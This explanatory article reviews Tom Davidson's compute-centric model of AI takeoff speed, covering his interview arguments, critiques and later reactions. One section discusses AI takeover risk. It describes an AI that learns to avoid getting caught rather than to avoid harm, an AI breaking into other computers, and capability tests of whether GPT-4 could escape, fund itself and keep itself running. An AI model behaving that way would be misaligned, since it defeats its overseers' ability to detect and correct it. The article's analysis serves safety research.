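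Davidson estimated that tens of millions of people work on new technology today. If there were billions of AIs as capable as top researchers, even a tenth of them would far outnumber that workforce. They might think 10 or 100 times faster than people, and a lab could copy the best of them as often as it liked. It could also assign them to the most useful problems, whereas human scientists tend to follow their interests. He thought this would produce about 100 times as many new ideas each year and make technology advance at least ten times faster.

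Economists have good reason to doubt this, because ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson said the scientific workforce had grown by 4% or 5% a year for 80 years, making it 23 to 50 times larger, while technological progress had if anything slowed. Einstein made several major breakthroughs in his spare time while working at a patent office, whereas today's physicists have the enormous machines at CERN and are making progress that Davidson called "pretty incremental".

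He answered that suddenly having 100 times as many researchers would produce at least a burst of progress, however hard new ideas are to find. The burst could last because these researchers would also design better chips, algorithms and robots, so their number might double every year. Davidson said that in standard growth models, this more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even when that difficulty rises steeply. The reasoning resembles Eth and Davidson's argument about software, except that here the AIs can also build more hardware.

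AIs would need robot bodies to do physical work, and there is little evidence about how quickly those could be built. Davidson observed that insects can double their numbers in days or weeks, so fast self-replication is physically possible. People he had asked guessed that a factory could build another factory like itself in a matter of months, but he hadn't seen a good analysis. He also calculated that if the world made as many tonnes of 50-kilogram robots as it makes of cars, it would produce around a billion robots a year. That figure is low, since 80 million cars at one and a half tonnes each weigh as much as 2.4 billion such robots. The harder part is making the motors, sensors and hands that a robot needs to do a technician's job, because a car plant can't switch to those right away.

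Davidson doubted that materials would run out early, because AIs could look for substitutes and much of the Earth has not been mined. But he could not rule out that a shortage of some irreplaceable material would stop the growth at, say, 100 billion robots. Mining the Moon would have to wait, because investors who could double their money every year would not want a project that takes ten years to pay off.

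Rodriguez found all this hard to believe, and Davidson said he would once have reacted the same way. He replied that big changes took perhaps hundreds of thousands of years among hunter-gatherers and centuries in farming societies, but have taken decades since the Industrial Revolution. Three periods are too few to establish a law, but they undermine the idea that today's growth rate is the natural one.

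Davidson expected inequality to rise by default, because a few companies would control the AIs. He also thought 1% of the world's output could eventually cover everyone's material needs. For 1% to equal all of today's output, output would have to grow 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year.

### A slow rollout

Explosive growth would have to wait until firms put AI to use. Davidson allowed about ten years for aligned AI to spread through the economy, but this is an average across very different industries. He expected long delays where companies deal directly with the public or face heavy regulation, and shorter ones in research, manufacturing and logistics. AI labs would adopt it soonest because they can tolerate a tool that is still rough.

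Labs may also choose to delay deployment. While AI is speeding up research, a company may see more value in using its chips to improve its next model than to serve customers. It would turn to customers once that progress ended, and by then it might have superhuman AI to offer. Adoption could then be very sudden, because such systems could adapt to a firm's way of working and persuade regulators with honest arguments that they were worth approving.

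The size of AI's economic effect is an unreliable warning sign. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it was adding even $3 trillion a year to the world economy, the value of automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. He thought this unlikely because he expected AI to be capable of over 60% of tasks, and probably over 85%, before it was that dangerous. He also reasoned that companies try hard to make AI profitable, while nobody is training it to take over the world. He described the 15% estimate as especially shaky.

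### Takeover risk and the case for going slowly

About a year before the interview, Davidson spent a morning estimating the chance that AI would take control of society and the economy from humans by 2070, and arrived at a little over 10%. He told Rodriguez that he would now put it close to 20%, because AI capable of taking control seemed more likely to exist by 2070 and might well arrive within 20 years, leaving less time to prepare. These estimates are his personal judgement and do not come from his takeoff model.

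Davidson worried that developers can reward what an AI does but can't directly check why it does it. An AI rewarded for correct answers to maths problems might come to care about helping people, or only about getting the answers right. If developers also penalise it for harming anyone, it might learn not to want to, or just not to get caught. Rodriguez compared this to punishing a child for eating ice cream before dinner, which may only teach the child to eat it in the closet. Davidson added that the problem gets much harder when the child is smarter than the parents. Fast progress makes it worse. If AI spends several years near human level, developers may notice it breaking into other computers and correct the problem, but they may not get the chance if it goes from well below human level to far above it in one year.

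Davidson therefore wanted developers to go especially slowly around human level, where they could try out alignment techniques on capable systems and develop tests that an AI can't easily game. He was most excited about testing for dangerous capabilities. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could escape to another computer, cover its own costs and keep itself running. GPT-4 did some of the steps well but got stuck on others. Davidson hoped that every lab would submit to such tests and promise not to release a model with dangerous capabilities, or train a stronger one, without a strong argument that it was safe. A government agency could later make this compulsory.

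A lab will keep a promise like that only if it believes its rivals are keeping it too. Over a ten-year takeoff, a company that discovers after three months that a competitor has cheated can still catch up. If AI can become 10 or 100 times smarter in six months, three months may decide the race, so every lab has a reason to cheat first. Davidson's answer was to let labs check on one another week by week. Each lab could then confirm that the others were holding back before deciding whether to keep doing so itself, which makes cooperation far easier to sustain than if labs had to trust one another from the start. The whole proposal depends on a lab being able to prove that it isn't secretly training a model, and Davidson didn't explain how it would do that.

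Near the end, Davidson suggested a different kind of safeguard, inspired by a book about ants. No ant understands what the colony is doing, yet the colony finds food and raises its young. Similarly, a team of narrow AIs that don't understand the larger task might do useful work with less risk than one very capable system. He admitted that the connection was "a little bit tenuous".

Davidson thought regulation could make AGI 10 or even 100 times more expensive to develop, and that this would be worth doing, but he did not think people could prevent AGI forever. If training AGI and buying the first robot-making equipment cost $1 trillion today, better chips and algorithms would cut the price to $100 billion, then $10 billion. He found it hard to imagine that nobody would have done it a century later for $10 million. On the trends he quoted for chips and algorithms, the price would fall that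 far in about 14 years, although a serious halt would presumably slow those trends too.

Rodriguez pointed out that the world had largely passed up nuclear power, despite its benefits. Davidson replied that countries that gave up nuclear power could burn fossil fuels instead, whereas nothing else would offer what AGI does. Regulation had made nuclear power more expensive, but the cost of AGI would keep falling. France gained only modestly from its reactors, while a country whose technology advanced 30 times faster than its neighbours' would be far ahead of them within a few years. And when nuclear fission offered a route to military power, the United States built the bomb despite the risks. He also doubted that a permanent ban would be desirable if safety tests eventually found no problems while millions of people were still dying of diseases that AI could help cure.

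## How did readers respond?

On 20 June 2023, a week before the final report came out, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long essay explaining Davidson's forecast. He offered it as penance for having been one of the people who called a smooth takeoff "slow". He begins by noting that Mount Everest is not a good place to ski, even though any point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

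Alexander also noticed that a "slow" takeoff reaches AGI sooner than a fast one, because weak AI has longer to help with the research. This holds even if there is a sudden breakthrough to be found, since researchers with AI help will find it sooner.

The essay includes a worked example of what 100 million AI researchers could do. Suppose 20,000 people work on AI software today and its efficiency doubles every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. By the time AGI arrives, the easy ideas are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. A hundred million AIs, each as productive as a person, would finish that in about two weeks, which the essay rounds up to a month. This assumes they never duplicate one another's work or wait for an experiment.

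Davidson's model includes a "wake-up", when investors realize what AI is worth and spending jumps. The best guess for its date was around 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late. He also suspected that forecasters adjust their assumptions, perhaps without noticing, until the answer matches what people around them believe, and the 2043 date for AGI was fairly close to common opinion in 2023. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no settled opinion for it to match.

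He was puzzled that Cotra had by then moved her date for human-level AI to about 2040, earlier than Davidson's, even though Davidson's model was supposed to add a reason to expect faster progress than hers did. A commenter pointed out that she had moved it partly because she now accepted the feedback loops that Davidson models. That resolves the contradiction, but it also means the two forecasts don't independently confirm each other.

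When Alexander changed the assumptions in the interactive version of the model, the date of AGI moved easily but the acceleration was hard to eliminate. It disappeared if he made extra researchers almost useless or made AI a very poor substitute for human labour. It also disappeared under the site's "conservative" preset, even after he restored those two settings, and he couldn't tell why. The acceleration survived many other changes, but all of them were made within the same model.

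### Objections that the definitions answer

Alexander described 100%-AI as able to do all human jobs, but Davidson had written about cognitive tasks. Several commenters then asked how AI would fix a bathroom pipe or find a leak in an attic, work that Davidson's forecast didn't include. One reader noticed the difference and called the original claim meaningfully narrower.

Another reader, who worked in a human resources team of eight, expected AI to let two people do the same work while the other six moved to new jobs. The reader asked whether AI would then have automated 75% of the jobs or none. Davidson weights tasks by what they paid in 2020. If the eight earn the same and AI could readily do six people's share, it has automated 75% of the team's cognitive work, whatever happens to the staff.

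A third commenter argued that calculators, spreadsheets and farm machinery had automated more than 20% of tasks long ago. Benjamin Hilton had raised a similar worry in January under the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum copy of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If the Industrial Revolution automated perhaps 70% of earlier work and full automation didn't follow within a few years, the argument might wrongly predict that it should have. Davidson agreed about the history but did not think it undermined the report. Weighting tasks by their 2020 pay excludes work that machines had already taken over by then. But it doesn't explain why automating the next 20% should lead quickly to automating the rest. That step depends on Davidson's further claim that AI will automate the research that improves AI.

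One Tesla owner wrote that his car's self-driving had improved at a dizzying rate for two years and then, for his purposes, stopped. He expected AI to make the easy gains and then get stuck in the same way. The definitions don't answer this objection. It is an argument for a large difficulty gap, and Davidson had made the same argument himself, using the reliability of drivers as an example. But we can't infer from one product's plateau how wide the gap is across all cognitive work.

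### How much can the bottlenecks hold back?

Economists use a number called ρ (rho) to describe how well one input can replace another. Davidson used −0.5 for research, which means that AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as laboratory equipment. One of Alexander's commenters objected that this assumes there are no bottlenecks, because enough AI could then replace any amount of any other input.

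That is wrong for any negative ρ. If the inputs that AI can't supply have a weight of *s*, unlimited AI labour speeds up research only to a ceiling:

*maximum speed-up = s^(1/ρ)*

Davidson had suggested *s* = 0.3 for research on computer chips. With ρ at −0.5, that gives a ceiling of about 11x, however many AIs there are. The commenter's better point was that ρ might change. An estimate of ρ from the mainframe era would have missed how computers changed accounting. They made calculation nearly free, so what remains of an accountant's job is mostly work that more calculation can't replace.

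Muireall Prase, who had written about explosive growth from the semiconductor industry's perspective, examined how Davidson chose his value for ρ. Economic data suggested −0.5. Davidson then imagined billions of AIs thinking 1,000 times faster than people and planning every experiment, and concluded that chip progress could plausibly be 100 times faster, which implies a ρ of about −0.25. Prase found even a tenfold speed-up hard to reconcile with how chip research works, and complained that Davidson hadn't described the thought experiments. The complaint is fair, because changing ρ from −0.5 to −0.25 raises the ceiling from 11x to 123x, so the result depends heavily on an intuition about an unprecedented situation.

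Prase also found that the model sometimes behaved strangely. For example, making AGI harder to train without changing the difficulty of 20%-AI brought the early milestones closer, probably because the model spaces out levels of automation between fixed points. Stretching the distance from 20% to 100% also stretches the levels below 20%, so AI reaches 5% sooner. A later critic on the EA Forum changed this part of the code and found that small adjustments could shift the forecasts substantially, so the model's dates for early milestones deserve little trust.

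### Davidson's replies

Hilton also asked whether the model accounted for unemployment and the falling price of automated work. Davidson replied about two hours later that it accounted for prices but not unemployment. He said unemployment would slow takeoff, though he expected the effect to be smaller in AI research than elsewhere.

Davidson called the treatment of profit a "significant weakness". The model assumes that investment rises faster after the wake-up and doesn't calculate whether a company would gain by spending more on AI. If companies can't capture much of the value they create, he wrote, they might be unable to pay for training runs much above $5 billion. He also considered the lack of data costs a significant limitation.

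Hilton and Davidson disagreed more about the growth theory that links research effort to progress. Hilton thought the evidence for such theories was thin. Davidson replied that he knew of no better method, short of studying where each future improvement would come from. He argued that extending past trends would give too slow a forecast if research effort grows faster than it used to. He was right, but the theory comes from data on human researchers, and the forecast depends on it holding for AI researchers too.

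On LessWrong, one reader calculated that the chips to run an AGI that did the work of ten brilliant people might cost $100 million, which would give the world plenty of warning before AI became cheap enough to matter. A reply noted that, in the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about ten trillion times as much compute as running it for one working year, so a developer able to afford the training could also afford to run a vast number of AI workers. If training took 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and running the AGI took the same compute as in the default settings, the ratio would fall to about three million, which would still allow a large workforce.

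One commenter noted that before a lab hands all its research to AI, it must trust the results enough to stop checking them, and wondered whether a lab that could do this had not already solved most of the alignment problem. One answer was that labs might establish that trust in other ways, for example by splitting the work among narrow systems or having AIs check one another. Another was that labs might hand over the research without good grounds for trust.

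The same exchange included a defence based on Davidson's definition that AI could still count as able to readily automate the research if distrust were the only obstacle. This preserves the definition, but AI speeds up progress only when researchers use it. If checking slows that use, the feedback loop slows and 100%-AI arrives later.

### Readers who expected it sooner

Readers argued most over Davidson's estimate that AGI would have taken 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, had written most of the post's introduction to the framework and praised the model as the best in the world. He then lowered its training requirement to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about three million times less, and cut the difficulty gap from 10,000x to 100x. He also doubled *r*, the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better.

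With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with explosive progress in mid-2028. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, Davidson's formulas and Cotra's estimate of the speed-up required imply that AI was probably doing more than 32% of the research tasks there. Kokotajlo's settings have so far matched events much better than the defaults, but this evidence covers only one lab, and his date for explosive progress is still in the future.

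Jacob Pfau made a related complaint about the people funding AI safety research. He had the impression that they expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the typical safety researcher did. He thought most safety researchers would put the training requirement between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, far below Davidson's median of 10³⁶. He wanted Open Philanthropy to find out why the estimates differed, and meanwhile to spend part of its budget as if the researchers were right. Someone replied on LessWrong that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to become safety researchers. Kokotajlo's settings and Pfau's range were both guesses in 2023, but by May Davidson himself had decided that his median was too high.

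One of Alexander's readers thought Davidson's model missed something already visible in GPT-4. To this reader, GPT-4 sounded like a smart person who kept losing their train of thought, which suggested that much of its ability was going unused. Reasoning models later made better use of AI's abilities, which supports the reader's comment.

In January 2024, niplav considered Davidson's model the most developed one available but thought takeoff might be much faster than it implied. The middle 80% of the model's outcomes ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. One of niplav's reasons concerned the assumption that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If AI can match a person with a tenth of that, ten times as many copies can run on the same chips. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain in both directions, so this alone is as much a reason for a wider range as for a shorter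 takeoff.

Davidson had also considered a better version of the argument from human evolution. Suppose evolution had been selecting animals for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then by a fluke it produces humans, who are slow but build cars and rockets. Humans would then be a leap in the ability evolution was selecting for, so a change in what it selected for couldn't explain their success. Davidson became only slightly more inclined to expect a sudden jump, since this is one imagined example and AI research differs from evolution.

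### Readers who expected a longer wait

Trent Kannegieter presented a review of the model to Davidson, who encouraged him to publish it. The review appeared in December 2023 and gave five arguments for longer timelines. In the discussion that followed, Kannegieter doubted that developers could give language models common sense just by making them bigger, and thought AGI was one or two major breakthroughs away. If he is right, AGI will come later than the model predicts. That alone doesn't make takeoff longer, because the delay could come before 20%-AI, and a breakthrough might then make the remaining steps quick.

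He also thought data was scarce in robotics and in specialised fields. Davidson's definition mostly excludes robotics but includes specialised knowledge, so a shortage of specialised data would widen the difficulty gap. This argument is stronger than the one about common sense, and it concerns a part of the model that Davidson had already told Hilton was weak.

Readers also discussed the supply of chips from Taiwan. Kannegieter agreed with a reader that new American factories would not make much difference for several years, even if everything went well. Losing Taiwan's output could make takeoff much longer. If algorithms improved 2.3-fold a year while the compute in the largest training runs stayed the same, crossing a gap of 3,000x would take almost ten years. AI's help with research would shorten that, as would moving chips from other uses to training.

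Other readers expected AI to level off as earlier technologies had. Aircraft went from about 56 km/h to more than three times the speed of sound in some 60 years and then stopped getting faster. No rocket had clearly outclassed the Saturn V of 1967. Davidson's model includes such limits, and he told Alexander they were one reason its curves flatten at the end. The analogy doesn't show whether AI will reach its limits before or after human level. The commenter who offered it granted that human brains already achieve human-level intelligence on about as much power as a light bulb.

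### How it felt to hear it

The forecast alarmed some readers. Greg Colbourn, replying to Kokotajlo's rerun of the model, called it very worrying and asked whether OpenAI could do something and whether a global moratorium was possible. One of Alexander's readers feared that governments would stop caring about citizens whose work they no longer needed, as some governments with large oil revenues do. He asked for someone to find a flaw in the reasoning so that he could sleep.

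Listeners reacted similarly to the interview, which 80,000 Hours also posted on the EA Forum. They praised Rodriguez for asking what a newcomer would ask, and one compared her to Sherlock Holmes's Watson. Another found Davidson's arguments compelling and agreed that people had to act, then noticed himself moving on to the laundry or the grocery shopping. He thought anyone who disagreed should have to show where the logic fails. That asks too much of critics, who can accept every step of Davidson's reasoning and still reject his three-year estimate because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

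### Later judgements

Kokotajlo had predicted that future work would build on the model instead of starting from scratch. A November 2023 debate on AI timelines and a January 2024 case for controlling powerful AIs both link to the LessWrong version of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The post also appears in the voting results of LessWrong's review of 2023's posts, published in February 2025. In a later comment on the post, a reader called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". The reader was right to add "unfortunately", since a model can be the best available because few people have tried to build another.

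In December 2025 people on LessWrong argued about what Open Philanthropy had believed before ChatGPT, and whether it had held back forecasts of fast progress until they became respectable. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's model wrote that a spreadsheet contained the basic argument by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out. So he was not following a trend, and many of his assumptions were older than they looked when the public first saw them.

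Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for slower timelines, still disagrees with the fast forecasts. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He had argued earlier that no existing trend requires AI to automate everything within two or three years, and that better software alone probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He also expected AI agents to struggle because of Moravec's paradox, which is that machines often find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning.

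The paradox matters less for 100%-AI, which doesn't have to handle objects. A late date for full automation that includes physical work is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff in Davidson's sense. The disagreement about software is harder to reconcile, because Davidson and Houlden gave better than even odds to the kind of explosion that Erdil thinks unlikely.
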